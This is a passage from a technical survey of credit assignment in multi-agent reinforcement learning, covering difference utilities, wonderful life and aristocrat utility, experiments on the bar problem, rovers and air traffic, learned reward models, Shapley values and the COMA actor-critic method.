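The midpoint is therefore the best term to subtract, up to an added constant, and aristocrat utility subtracts it when the odds are even. The remaining noise, Var(Δ), arises because teammates change how much agent i's choice matters, and no difference utility can remove it. When G is a plain sum of the agents' contributions, Δ is the same in every trial, so no noise remains.

The best weights change if the agent favours one action. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states more generally, again under approximations that it calls benign, that the best h is a weighted average of G over the agent's actions, with weights chosen by the designer. If an agent takes one of two actions in 90% of trials, its average for the rare action is noisier, so the comparison between the two averages is most precise when h gives the rare action a weight of 0.9.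 Using the agent's own probabilities as weights gives that action only 0.1 and makes the variance of the comparison about eight times as large.

In the congestion example, suppose each of the ten other agents independently goes to A with probability 0.6. G is then 0.16 higher on average if agent i joins B rather than A. The last column of the table compares the rewards by the number of trials of each action that agent i needs for this gap to equal two standard errors.

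| Private reward | Join A (six others at A, four at B) | Join B (six others at A, four at B) | Trials of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward G | 4.23 | 4.38 | 42 |
| Wonderful life utility, clamped to absence | −0.03 | +0.12 | 6 |
| Wonderful life utility, clamped to both places | −0.12 | +0.03 | 6 |
| Wonderful life utility, clamped to half at each place | −0.09 | +0.05 | 5 |
| Aristocrat utility, even odds | −0.07 | +0.07 | 5 |

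The gap between A and B is the same in every row apart from rounding, as it must be for difference utilities. Subtracting any sensible term gives most of the improvement, and the choice among the four terms makes little difference here.

The advantage over G grows with the population. Suppose we add ten more pairs of places like A and B that agent i never visits, each pair with ten more people who split in the same way. With G as its reward, agent i now needs about 530 trials of each action instead of 42. The other numbers do not change, because the value of the additional places cancels.

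### A reward that depends on the policy it trains

Aristocrat utility has a self-consistency problem. Computing it requires the agent's current action probabilities, but the agent changes those probabilities as it learns from the reward, so a reward function computed from the earlier probabilities is no longer the agent's aristocrat utility.

This can mislead an agent that stores an average reward for each action. Suppose that, with the others' actions fixed, three actions give G values of 0, 8 and 10. While the agent almost always takes the first action, the second has an aristocrat utility of about 8. Later, when the agent almost always takes the third action, the third has a utility of about 0, because its G value is now close to the average. The stored value of 8 makes the second action look better than the third, although it is worse. If the agent tries the second action again, it receives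 about −2, and the stored value starts to fall.

The reward is still factored at any given moment, but comparing rewards that the agent received under different policies causes a problem. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, attribute this problem to value-based learning and say that earlier work used default actions for this reason. They avoid it by using the average as a policy-gradient baseline, which contributes zero to the gradient in expectation.

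Wolpert and Tumer avoid the problem by clamping to the average action. Aristocrat utility subtracts the average of G over the agent's actions, whereas this version of the wonderful life utility subtracts G at the average action. They describe this as roughly a mean-field approximation, which replaces a varying quantity with its average before computing the result. It is exact if G is linear in agent i's action and should be close if G is smooth. In the congestion example, placing half a person at each location gives G = 4.33, compared with the true average of 4.31.

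For the bar simulation, Wolpert and Tumer assumed that every agent was equally likely to choose any of its actions. They kept this assumption throughout training, so the reward function never changed. They expected the assumption to be more accurate early in training, before agents had specialized. Even this crude version did better in their tests than clamping to absence.

The average action is useful only if G has a sensible value there. A formula for crowding can accept a fractional number of people, but the average of two rover positions may be a point between them where there is another valuable rock. Clamping to that point would still give a factored reward, though it might remove little noise.

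### Charging agents for the harm they cause

Economists have a similar remedy for externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person who makes a choice. A charge equal to the harm makes that person take it into account. If G is the sum of everyone's benefits, the wonderful life utility with a null action equals the agent's own benefit minus the net loss it causes everyone else. In the congestion example, the agent that joins A receives a benefit of 0.31 and reduces the total benefit of the six already there by 0.34, so its wonderful life utility is −0.03.

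In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari identify this reward with the Groves mechanism, in which each participant's payoff is its marginal contribution to G. Economists developed such mechanisms for people who may misreport private information, such as how much they value a public project. Wolpert and Tumer see no need for mechanisms that elicit honesty in a team of learning programs, because the designer sets the programs' goals directly.

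That also lets the designer choose a clamped action other than absence. Wolpert and Tumer argue that conventional economic techniques omit this option because they do not account for signal-to-noise. In one test by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, each agent chose three of four music formats by naming the one to leave out. Clamping this choice to zero meant leaving out no format, so the clamped agent had all four. The Groves version, which clamped the agent to having no formats, performed worse.

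### Limits

All these rewards require a value of G for actions that the agent did not take. If G is a known formula, this value may be easy to calculate, and in the bar simulation an agent needs only one attendance figure. But some global rewards, such as a firm's profit, can only be measured, and the measurement does not show what the profit would have been if one employee had acted differently. Learned estimates of G can sometimes supply the missing values.

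A simulator can supply the missing values, but Foerster and colleagues note that each agent's difference reward requires a separate counterfactual simulation. For a thousand agents with seven actions each, wonderful life utility takes up to 1,000 extra evaluations of G per trial, and aristocrat utility takes 6,000. Foerster and colleagues add that a suitable default action can be hard to choose in many applications.

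Random events outside the team cancel only if they affect both terms of the difference utility equally. If a simulated storm lowers G, the designer can include the same storm in the clamped calculation. If the designer instead subtracts a calculated value from a measured one, any measurement error stays in the reward.

Difference utilities can also give no credit for useful work when agents are redundant. Suppose G is 1 if at least one of two rovers photographs a rock. If both do, removing either rover leaves G at 1, so each receives a wonderful life utility of zero. Each rover's aristocrat utility is also zero, because G stays at 1 whatever that rover does while the other photographs the rock.

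The zeros correctly indicate that either rover could stop without loss, but not that G would fall if both stopped. Suppose each rover could instead do another task that adds 0.1 to G. If one switches, G rises to 1.1 and that rover's reward rises from 0 to 0.1. If both switch in the same trial, G falls to 0.2. Learning from G would give them the same incentive to switch, so subtracting a term neither causes nor solves this problem. Clamping both rovers together would credit each of them with the photograph, but if they are the only agents, that reward is just G.

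## Tests of difference utilities in large collectives

Theory suggests that agents learning from a difference utility should reach the same performance as agents learning from the global reward G, but sooner, and that this advantage should grow with the number of agents. Experiments from 1999 onwards tested this, first on a game about a crowded bar and later on search problems, planetary rovers and air traffic.

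### The bar problem

Wolpert and colleagues based their bar simulation on economist Brian Arthur's problem, in which people guess whether a bar will be too crowded to enjoy. The simulation has 168 agents, and a night's value peaks at six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week. Each night's value is multiplied by a weight. In one version of the game, all seven nights have a weight of 1, and in the other, a single night has a weight of 7 and the rest have a weight of 0.

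Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward for every night. After a visit, it moves that night's estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. It picks its next night at random but favours nights with high estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly it favours them. The temperature falls over time, so the agents explore less.

Wolpert and colleagues used the same learning settings throughout and changed only the reward. The agents received one of three rewards: G, an equal share of their chosen night's value, or the wonderful life utility with the agent's action clamped to absence. The table shows typical results after 2,000 weeks when all nights had equal weight.

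| Private reward | Attendance | Average global reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful life utility | 6 agents on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |
| Global reward G | Between the other two in quality | 6.01 |
| Equal share | Roughly even, about 24 a night | 3.25 |

The formula for G gives 13.24 for the best arrangement, which overcrowds one night to keep the other six from overcrowding, and 3.08 for an exactly even spread.

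Equal shares did worst because they draw agents to quieter nights until attendance is even. An even split puts 24 agents on each night, which is a local minimum of the global reward G, so moving a single agent to another night would raise G. In the single-night version, an agent's share is positive however crowded the valuable night becomes, and the other nights give no reward, so every agent has an incentive to attend the valuable night. In both versions, G fell as the agents learned.

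Agents that learned from G took 1,250 weeks to reach the optimum in the single-night version, 5 times as long as agents with the wonderful life utility. With equal nights they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the wonderful life agents, so the 6.01 in the table comes from agents that were still learning. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer describe the same experiment and give the single-night ratio as "more than 4 times".

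The difference in noise is much larger than these ratios suggest. If all the agents in the single-night version still pick at random, one more visitor on the valuable night lowers G by 0.40 on average, while the other 167 agents make G vary with a standard deviation of about 1.9. An agent that learns from G needs about 640 weeks before this effect equals two standard errors. With the wonderful life utility, the standard deviation is only 0.18, so the agent needs just one visit to the valuable night, which takes about seven weeks. Agents using this utility still needed roughly 250 to 310 weeks to converge, probably because they spent most of that time on other parts of the process, such as waiting for the temperature to fall and settling which six agents should attend.

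Wolpert and colleagues also varied N in the single-night version and compared results after 2,000 weeks. Equal shares did badly at every size. G worked well in small groups but worse as N grew, and this decline was steeper when all nights had equal weight. Increasing N hardly affected the results for the wonderful life utility.

These results are better evidence for dilution than most of the deep-learning comparisons. Every agent learned separately, so shared parameters could not hide the problem. The best attendance on the valuable night is six regardless of the number of agents. Agents with another factored reward succeeded at collective sizes where agents with G struggled, so the task itself had not become too hard.

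### Which action to clamp

Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, returned to the game with 60 agents and a capacity parameter of 3. They kept the temperature constant, had the agents give less weight to old rewards, and averaged the results over 100 runs of 500 weeks. They compared G with three versions of the wonderful life utility, which clamped an agent's action to absence, to attending every night, and to the average action.

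Agents quickly reached the optimum when the reward calculation clamped their action to the average action, and they did nearly as well when it clamped their action to absence. Clamping to attendance every night worked about as badly as using the global reward G. The choice of clamped action affects only the noise in the reward, so noise explains this poor result.

The choice of clamped action made little difference in the earlier example with two places, A and B. But in that example, clamping an agent to both places adds only one that it did not visit. In the bar problem, clamping an agent to every night adds six that it did not attend, and its reward varies with the attendance on all six.

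Wolpert and Tumer then had each agent attend several nights a week, from two to six, while still choosing among seven options. Results from clamping to full attendance improved as the number of nights rose. At six nights, they matched those from clamping to the average action, which was then six-sevenths attendance on each night. The clamped action seems to work best when it resembles what agents typically do. The music-format test fits this pattern, since its agents chose three of four formats and did better when clamped to all four than to none.

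In their 2001 experiments, Wolpert and Tumer also varied the number of agents, up to about 320. They scored each group after 500 weeks on a scale from 0, for an even spread, to 1, for the optimum. Agents rewarded with G did adequately in small groups but fell behind as the groups grew. Agents rewarded with wonderful life utilities maintained their scores much better, though how well depended on the clamped action.

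Wolpert and Tumer repeated the original 60-agent game at a range of temperatures to check whether the learning settings had happened to suit the wonderful life utility. Agents rewarded with G did well only in a narrow range of temperatures, and even their best results were worse than those of the two better clamps. Clamping to the average action worked at almost any temperature that did not make the agents' choices nearly random.

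### Agents that copy one another

Wolpert and colleagues also built a game in which some agents directly control what others do. Each "leader" picks a night, and two "followers" have to attend on the same night. The global reward is the sum of a value for each trio, and that value depends on the nights its three members attend.

When only the leader is clamped, its followers stay on the night it chose, so the reward is not necessarily factored. Wolpert and colleagues chose the values so that leaders given this reward would drive G to its minimum.

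Putting each leader in a group with its two followers, clamping all three together and giving them the same reward fixed the problem. Agents in these groups performed optimally, while agents in random groups of three started badly and got worse. At week 500, a program regrouped the agents by putting together those whose past choices were most strongly correlated, and the system quickly reached the optimum.

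The same remedy worked with randomly generated values, after performance fell briefly. But the correct groups were unusually easy to find, because all three agents in each trio always chose the same night. In a system with weaker influences, agents' choices could also be correlated because of a common cue, such as the weather.

### Choosing devices and packing bins

Many search problems have no natural agents, but a designer can assign one to each variable. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* does this for a collection of measuring devices with different errors. Each agent decides whether to include its device, and the aim is to make the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible:

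error = |Σ_j n_j a_j| / Σ_j n_j

Here a_j is the error of device j, and n_j is 1 if its agent includes it and 0 if not.

With 100 devices and 200 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs, agents that learned from the global reward G made little progress. Agents with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a greedy search that kept any random change that improved the result. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility did up to twenty times better than greedy search.

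Some improvement with size is automatic, because errors cancel better in a larger average even if the agents choose at random. Only the aristocrat utility improved faster than random choice. Noise alone can't easily explain why the wonderful life utility did not. When an agent tries its two actions equally often, the wonderful life utility with clamping to exclusion has twice the variance of the aristocrat utility in comparing those actions, so it should need only about twice as many trials.

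Wolpert and colleagues combined learning agents with simulated annealing, a search method that proposes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local maximum. In their version, learning agents propose the changes, and the annealing rule determines whether to accept them. One test was to pack 20 items into as few bins of capacity 12 as possible, with each agent choosing the bin for one item. The agents trained on a smoother score that favoured full and empty bins. The table gives the results after 200 steps.

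| Method | Average bins used | Runs within one bin of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with wonderful life utility, plus annealing | 3.32 | 72% |
| Agents with wonderful life utility alone | 3.52 | 64% |
| Annealing alone | 6.00 | 0% |
| Agents with G, plus annealing | 7.84 | 0% |
| Agents with G alone | 7.84 | 0% |

The choice of reward mattered far more than the annealing rule, which did not help agents that learned from G. Those agents performed worse than annealing with purely random proposals. Wolpert and colleagues attribute this gap to more careful tuning of the annealing method.

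*Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* found a similar ordering with 200 control settings. The agents adjusted the settings of randomly wired simulated circuits until the circuits could add or multiply. On average over 1,000 circuits, learning from G was only slightly better than annealing, while the wonderful life utility was considerably better. The paper had predicted that agents learning from G would do no better than annealing once a system was large enough, because their moves would be essentially random.

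### Rovers and air traffic

Agents in the bar and search problems observe nothing before they act. Agogino and Tumer, in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems*, gave each simulated rover eight sensor readings and a small neural network to turn them into movements. The rovers had 15 steps to observe points of interest on a plane. Closer observations were worth more, and only the closest rover's observation of each point counted towards G.

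The rovers learned by evolution. Each kept ten networks, usually picked the best, changed its weights at random and used it for a whole trial. It then scored the new network and discarded the worst in its collection. Agogino and Tumer compared three scores:

- the global reward G;
- a selfish score, which counted all of a rover's observations as if it were alone;
- a difference utility, which paid a rover only when it was closest to a point.

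The tests used 10 rovers in a fixed environment and 30 in one that changed between trials. Scores specific to each rover outperformed the global reward, G, by up to 600%.

The paper correctly defines the difference utility as the value of the closest observation minus what the next-closest rover would have contributed. It then gives a simplified formula that omits the subtraction. This formula is not factored, because it gives a rover full credit for moving slightly closer than a teammate, even if the rover could have added more to the global reward G by visiting an unobserved point. Any result that relies on the simplified formula is therefore weaker evidence for difference utilities.

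In *Coordinating Multi-Rover Systems*, Tumer and Agogino later reported gains of up to 400% over G. The advantage grew much larger with more rovers, as dilution would predict, but also with noisier and more limited sensors.

In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) used FACET, a NASA air traffic simulator that the US aviation authority and industry also use. They placed agents at fixes, the locations that make up a flight plan. Each agent set the required distance between aircraft passing through its fix. A longer distance reduces crowding downstream but delays aircraft upstream. The global reward penalized both delay and congestion, and the congestion penalty rose exponentially once a sector exceeded its official capacity.

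The agents used a simple table of estimated rewards. With personalized rewards, they reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that learned from G, and by up to 67% compared with a current industry approach that simulates various changes and selects the best. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents hold flights on the ground and reroute them, and the reductions rose to as much as 80% and 85%, respectively. These are all best-case figures, so the typical gain may be smaller.

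### Simple learners and exact calculations

These tests establish that G is a poor reward for simple learners in large groups. They are weaker evidence of how much a better learner could recover from it. Most of the agents kept one running average per action, and those averages become outdated as the other agents change. A learner that tracked the drift in G, as the Kalman filter of Chang, Ho and Kaelbling does, might have narrowed the gap between G and the difference utilities. So might a policy-gradient learner with a good baseline or a network shared by all the agents. Wolpert or Tumer was also an author of every experiment, so the results come from a small group of researchers.

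In most of the tasks, each decision earned an immediate reward, even when the agents repeated it for thousands of weeks. The rover trials lasted 15 steps, but each network received one score for the whole trial, and the evolutionary algorithm did not need to assign credit to individual steps. Difference utilities address credit among agents, and these tests do not show how well they work when it is also unclear which of an agent's actions earned the reward.

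Finally, the researchers could calculate G for actions that an agent had not taken, because the bar and device problems have known formulas for G and they could rerun a simulated circuit with one control set to zero.

Air traffic is more demanding because each agent's difference reward needs its own simulation. The runs in the 2007 tests took seconds, but FACET took 15 minutes to simulate a day with 60,000 flights. At that speed, computing exact rewards for 100 agents would take 25 hours for each simulated day. Tumer and Agogino therefore also tested two estimates of the difference reward that took less computation.

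## Estimating counterfactual rewards when the objective cannot be recomputed

Without a formula or a simulator for G, a designer who wants to use a difference utility must estimate the counterfactual rewards using only a record of what the agents did and how well the group scored. Some methods need every agent's actions, while others need only the agent's own actions and the score.

### Bias and estimation noise

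Suppose the designer wants to subtract a term h(a_-i) but has only an estimate of it, ĥ(a_-i). Agent i then receives

g_i = G(a_i, a_-i) − ĥ(a_-i)

The estimate's error, however large, is the same for all of agent i's actions, so the reward is still a difference utility and therefore still factored. The error can only add noise, and a constant error does no harm to an agent that compares averages.

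Some designers instead fit a model Ĝ and use it for both terms:

g_i = Ĝ(a_i, a_-i) − Ĝ(c_i, a_-i)

An error that is the same for both actions cancels, but one that depends on a_i remains and biases the estimate. If the model overestimates the reward for a worse action by more than the true gap between it and a better one, the reward is no longer factored, and the agent learns the wrong action however many trials it runs.

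Even an unbiased estimate can do more harm than good if it adds more noise than it removes. In the two-action example, each agent adds 0 or 1 to G, so G ranges from 0 to N. Suppose the designer subtracts an estimate of the teammates' total whose random error is independent in each trial and has a standard deviation of 0.05N.

| Agents (N) | Standard deviation of teammates' total | Standard deviation of the error | Trials of each action, using G | Trials of each action, subtracting the estimate |
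|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 18 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 5 | 198 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 50 | 1,998 | 20,000 |

The range of G grows in proportion to N, but the teammates' total varies only in proportion to √N. If an estimate's error is the same percentage of that range at every team size, the error grows faster than the variation in the teammates' total. The estimate therefore helps a team of ten, makes no difference to a team of a hundred, and makes a team of a thousand learn ten times more slowly.

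### Fitting a model of the global reward

The most direct substitute for a simulator is a model that predicts G from everyone's actions. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer (2012) built one for air traffic. Their agents again set the distance between aircraft at fixes, and G penalized delay and congestion. For each airport, one small neural network predicted delay and another predicted congestion, using only the actions of the agents around that airport. They trained the networks on 10,000 random examples before the agents started learning. An agent's reward was the model's output for the actual actions minus its output with that agent's distance set to zero.

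Both terms come from the model, so the estimate may be biased. But an agent's action affects only the networks for nearby airports. The other networks give the same output in both terms, so their outputs and errors cancel.

In the largest test, with 395 agents, 400 airports and 14,295 flights, this reward greatly outperformed both G and a local reward. Proper and Tumer also trained agents on the model's estimate of G without subtracting anything. Those agents did about as well as agents trained on the true G, or slightly worse at the largest scale, so the improvement came from the subtraction. The method requires separate delay and congestion figures for each airport, which a designer who sees only the total would not have.

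Proper and Tumer, in *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, reported similar gains with models trained either in advance or during learning. Compared with learning from G, the reward rose by nearly 200% in a bar problem, and costs fell by 25% in an air traffic problem.

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, kept the measured reward and modelled only the term to subtract. At each step, the team takes joint action a in state s and receives a reward r. They train a network R̂ to predict r from s and a, and then give agent i an estimated aristocrat utility:

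g_i = r − Σ_b π_i(b | s) R̂(s, b, a_-i)

Here π_i(b | s) is the probability that agent i takes action b in state s. Agent i uses the discounted sum of these rewards from the current step onwards in its policy gradient. The calculation takes one network query for each of the agent's own actions, so eight agents with five actions each need 40 queries per step.

Training R̂ is an ordinary prediction problem with fixed targets. COMA (Foerster et al.) instead learns to predict the whole future return, which changes as the policies change.

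Castellini and colleagues tested teams of three, five and eight agents on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs per setting. In one task the agents had to spread out over landmarks, and in the other they had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Agents trained with exact difference rewards learned good policies at every team size. Agents trained with the learned network matched them in the landmark task with three agents but fell short in larger teams. In the pursuit task they came close at every team size. In both tasks they outperformed agents trained with COMA and the other methods that had no access to the true reward function.

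The network's errors help explain the difference between the tasks. Computing the subtracted term requires predictions for actions that the agents rarely take, so the network has little data on them. On states and actions drawn uniformly at random, its errors grew with team size in the landmark task but stayed low in the pursuit task. Tuning may also have contributed, because Castellini and colleagues chose the learning rates with three agents and reused them for larger teams.

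They also added artificial noise to the values in the subtracted average. Normal and uniform noise had little effect, partly because independent errors cancel. With five equally likely actions, averaging cuts the error variance by a factor of five. Replacing some values with zero distorted the difference reward more. In a one-step task, however, this distortion does not depend on the action the agent took, so it adds noise without biasing the comparison between actions.

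In tasks with more than one step, subtracting the estimates can change the expected gradient, because an agent's action can change later states and therefore the terms subtracted there. Castellini and colleagues state that the expected gradient is unchanged even when the network is wrong, but this is true only of the estimate for the current step. Suppose agent i can open a gate at step 1, which lets a teammate collect a reward of 1 at step 2 whatever agent i does then. If agent i opens the gate, the measured reward at step 2 and the subtracted average are both 1, so agent i gets no credit for opening it.

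This happens even with a perfect network, for the same reason that clamping too small an effect set can make a reward unfactored. Subtracting only the current step's average from the full return would avoid the bias but leave in the noise from later steps.

### Models for large groups of interchangeable agents

A model that takes every agent's action as an input gets larger as the team grows. If the agents are interchangeable, G depends only on how many take each action in each state. In *Learning and Exploiting Shaped Reward Models for Large Scale Multiagent RL*, Singh, Kumar and Lau trained a model Ĝ on these counts divided by N, so its input is the same size for any number of agents.

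Replacing one agent's action changes these inputs by only 1/N, so the difference reward is approximately

g(s, a) ≈ (1/N) × [∂Ĝ/∂n(s, a) − ∂Ĝ/∂n(c)]

where n(s, a) is the fraction of agents in state s taking action a, and n(c) is the fraction in the default state taking the default action. Singh and colleagues found that using these slopes worked better than subtracting two outputs of the model. The slopes are faster to compute, and they were concerned that an inaccurate model early in training could distort the scale of the policy gradient. Adding a constant to Ĝ doesn't affect the slopes, but errors in the slopes themselves cause bias, and a model can predict G well while having poor slopes.

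In simulated air traffic, the method performed about as well as competing methods with 20 aircraft and better with 50 and 100. Agents that learned from G made no visible progress. In a navigation task with 3 to 20 agents, the method did worse than two standard methods when there were three agents. Singh and colleagues suggest that their approximation, which assumes a large N, may be inaccurate for so few agents.

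The air traffic simulator reports a separate penalty for each aircraft. Fitting the model only to the total penalty gave worse results than fitting it to the separate penalties, because overestimates in some places could cancel underestimates in others.

### Local information and a broadcast score

Agents may be unable to observe one another at all. Colby, Curran and Tumer (2015), in *Approximating Difference Evaluations with Local Information*, assumed that each agent sees only its own state and action, together written z_i, and a broadcast value of G. The agent keeps an estimate of G for each z_i and updates it after every trial:

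Ĝ_i(z_i) ← (1 − α) Ĝ_i(z_i) + αG

The setting α controls how quickly it forgets old values. The agent then learns from

g_i = G − Ĝ_i(c_i)

where c_i is a fixed default state and action. In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, this reward gave almost ten times the performance of G. It eventually did nearly as well as the exact difference reward, but took much longer.

The reason for this success is unclear. In the bar problem, Ĝ_i(c_i) is a running average from trials in which agent i took the default action. It hardly responds to what the teammates do in the current trial, so subtracting it leaves nearly all of their noise in the reward. Subtracting the average may help by keeping rewards close to zero. If an agent's value estimates start at zero and G is always positive, the first night it tries will look better than all the untried ones, and the agent may stick with it. Giving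 agents G minus its recent average would test this.

*Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to rovers, using a neural network for Ĝ_i. With 10 rovers, performance was 23% higher than with G and reached 88% of the level achieved with the exact difference reward. With 100 rovers, it was 49% higher than with G but reached only 79% of the exact reward's level. The advantage over G grew with team size, as expected from dilution, but so did the shortfall from the exact reward.

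Colby and colleagues say that their approximation loses the guarantee of factoredness. They tested factoredness by making random moves in a million random states, and found agreement with G in 94% of states with 10 rovers and 78% with 100. However, they compared the change in G with the sign of Ĝ_i, not with the reward the rovers received, which was G − Ĝ_i(c_i). For a given network Ĝ_i, the subtracted term does not depend on the rover's current action, so the reward still rises and falls with G.

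Bias can also enter through the subtracted value. Each rover chose among a population of candidate policies, each with its own Ĝ_i, so this value could differ between candidates and change their ranking.

Colby and colleagues expect the estimates to improve as the other agents' policies settle. But G also becomes less noisy as they settle, so the estimates are worst beforehand, when agents most need them. Singh and colleagues found that a local model remained inaccurate with 50 aircraft, while their count-based model learned to predict the reward well.

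Agents could also exchange a few messages. King, Forer and colleagues (2018), in *Surrogate Difference Evaluations with Limited Peer to Peer Communications*, report 95% performance with 0.04% as much communication.

### Filtering out a drifting background

The Kalman filter of Chang and colleagues also uses only local observations and G. Its model of the drifting background is

G_t = r(s_t) + b_t

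b_{t+1} = b_t + random change

where r(s_t) is the agent's own reward in its current state and b_t is everything else. After each step, the agent compares G with the sum of its two estimates and divides the error between them, with more going to the less certain one. For example, suppose it expects r = 2 and b = 30 but observes G = 40, an error of 8. If its uncertainty about b has nine times the variance of its uncertainty about r, and the two are unrelated, it raises r by 0.8 and b by 7.2. It then learns from its estimate of r instead of from G.

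Chang and colleagues first tested a single agent with artificial noise that followed this model exactly. The agent's own rewards were at most 20, but the noisy signal ranged from about −10 to 250. The filter recovered the differences between states, although every estimate was about 4 too low. This offset was harmless because it was the same for every state and action. In a task the agent could end early, however, losing 4 points at every step would give it a reason to stop too soon.

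The ten-agent grid test also suited the filter because the agents did not interfere with one another. A simulated radio network was a harder test, in which eight relays moved on a 4 × 4 grid to keep senders connected to a receiver. Averaged over ten runs, the network performed better when the relays used the filter than when they learned directly from G.

The assumption about drift can also cause bias. If an agent's action permanently improves its teammates' results, the filter can attribute the improvement to b, and the agent then gets too little credit for the action.

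### Dividing up the group's return

Some tasks give a single reward at the end of an episode, so the designer also has to work out when the useful actions happened. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, trained a neural network on complete records of episodes, including how each one ended. For each agent i and step t, the network predicts a reward R̂(i, t). Training makes the sum of these predictions match the episode's return G by minimizing

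(G − Σ_i Σ_t R̂(i, t))²

together with a term for how well the network predicts each agent's actions. The method then converts the predictions into positive weights and gives each agent

r_{i,t} = w_{i,t} × w_t × G

The weights w_t add up to 1 over the episode, and at each step the weights w_{i,t} add up to 1 over the agents. The rewards therefore always add up to G.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method with MAPPO on three small StarCraft-style battles and three football scenarios. In all six, it earned higher returns than four other ways of dividing the reward. Dividing the return equally among agents and steps led to an early plateau. The largest team had only ten agents, so the tests do not show whether the method overcomes dilution in groups of hundreds. In an earlier version of the work, Kapoor and colleagues reported that single-agent algorithms given the redistributed rewards did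 at least as well as standard multi-agent methods.

A network can match the total without giving each agent the right share. Its input includes how the episode ended, so it may be able to predict G from that alone and divide it equally, which would fit the total just as well as a correct division. Singh and colleagues had this problem when they fitted only the total, but it is more serious here because the designer has no separate rewards to fit.

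If the weights don't depend on an agent's actions, its reward is a fixed fraction of G and dilution is as bad as before. If they do, the reward may not be factored. Suppose one action gives G = 10 and a 10% share for the agent, while another gives G = 9 and a 40% share. Switching to the second action raises the agent's reward from 1 to 3.6, although the team does worse.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that their method preserves the best policies because it is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to each reward. But the function in their proof also depends on the return of the whole episode, which the standard theorem does not allow. The proof adds the redistributed reward to the original team reward, but that would not fix the problem in the example, since the agent would still prefer 9 + 3.6 to 10 + 1.

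### Averaging over coalitions

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides G among the agents using a fixed rule instead of a learned one. If agents join the team one at a time, each agent's contribution is the increase in G when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible joining orders. If G is zero when the team is empty, the values add up to the full team's G.

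Unlike a difference reward, the Shapley value gives credit to redundant agents, such as two rovers that photograph the same rock. Whichever rover joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each rover's average over the two possible orders is 0.5.

As a private reward, however, the Shapley value is not generally factored. If one of the rovers switches to the separate task worth 0.1, G rises but the rover's Shapley value falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The rover would therefore keep taking the redundant photograph, whereas a difference reward would encourage the switch.

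An exact calculation also needs many values of G, one for each possible coalition (a subset of the agents, with the rest absent). In general, this means 1,024 values for ten agents, about a million for twenty and about 10^30 for a hundred.

Sampling random orders can take fewer evaluations of G than the exact calculation, but it adds estimation noise. Suppose one success is enough for G = 1 and every agent succeeds. In each sampled order, the first agent to join gets all the credit. With ten agents, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.03 takes 100 orders, or about 1,000 evaluations, which is no fewer than the exact calculation needs. With a hundred agents, assigning credit for a single trial with the same relative accuracy takes about 1,100 orders, or 110,000 evaluations.

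TAR² and an earlier method, STAS, approximate the Shapley value by sampling coalitions inside a neural network. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, STAS generally outperformed two versions of AREL, a method that divides rewards without Shapley values, but did worse than TAR². The methods also differ in other ways, so these results don't show how much averaging over coalitions helps.

With a learned model of G, each evaluation could take little compute. But many coalitions leave out a large part of the team, and a model trained only on the full team has no data about those coalitions. Castellini and colleagues already found large errors when their network had to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions by teams of up to eight agents.

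## Counterfactual baselines in actor-critic learning

A designer who cannot recompute G can also learn the counterfactual values while training the policies. Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that predicts the expected total reward. The agents use the critic only during training, so it can take all of their actions as input.

A critic can estimate V(s), the value of a state, or Q(s, a), the value of a joint action in that state. The team's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the same for every agent, so it still mixes each agent's effect with those of its teammates.

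### COMA

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent its own advantage in a method called counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA:

A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | s) Q(s, b, a_-i)

The second term is the average value of agent i's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and the algorithm records the states, actions and global rewards.
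2. The critic's predictions move towards a target that combines the rewards of the next few steps with the critic's own later predictions.
3. For each agent, the critic takes the state and the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action open to that agent.
4. The algorithm computes A_i from these values, multiplies it by agent i's score and updates the policy.

The third step keeps the critic small. With five agents and ten actions each, a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000 outputs, whereas COMA's critic needs ten. The agents share one critic, although Yang and Liu describe COMA as needing N critics.

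In a one-step task with an exact critic, Q equals G, and A_i is the aristocrat utility. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes COMA as a difference reward that comes from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. In longer tasks, Q also includes later rewards, so an agent that opens a gate for a teammate gets credit for what the teammate collects afterwards.

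Both terms of A_i come from the critic, so errors that differ between agent i's actions can bias the policy gradient, as with a fitted model of G.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles with three to five agents, using 35 runs per method. The table gives average win rates late in training. Like COMA, the methods in the two middle columns use a critic that sees the whole state, but they subtract a value that is the same for every agent.

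| Team | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic for V | Central critics for Q and V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 83% | 87% |
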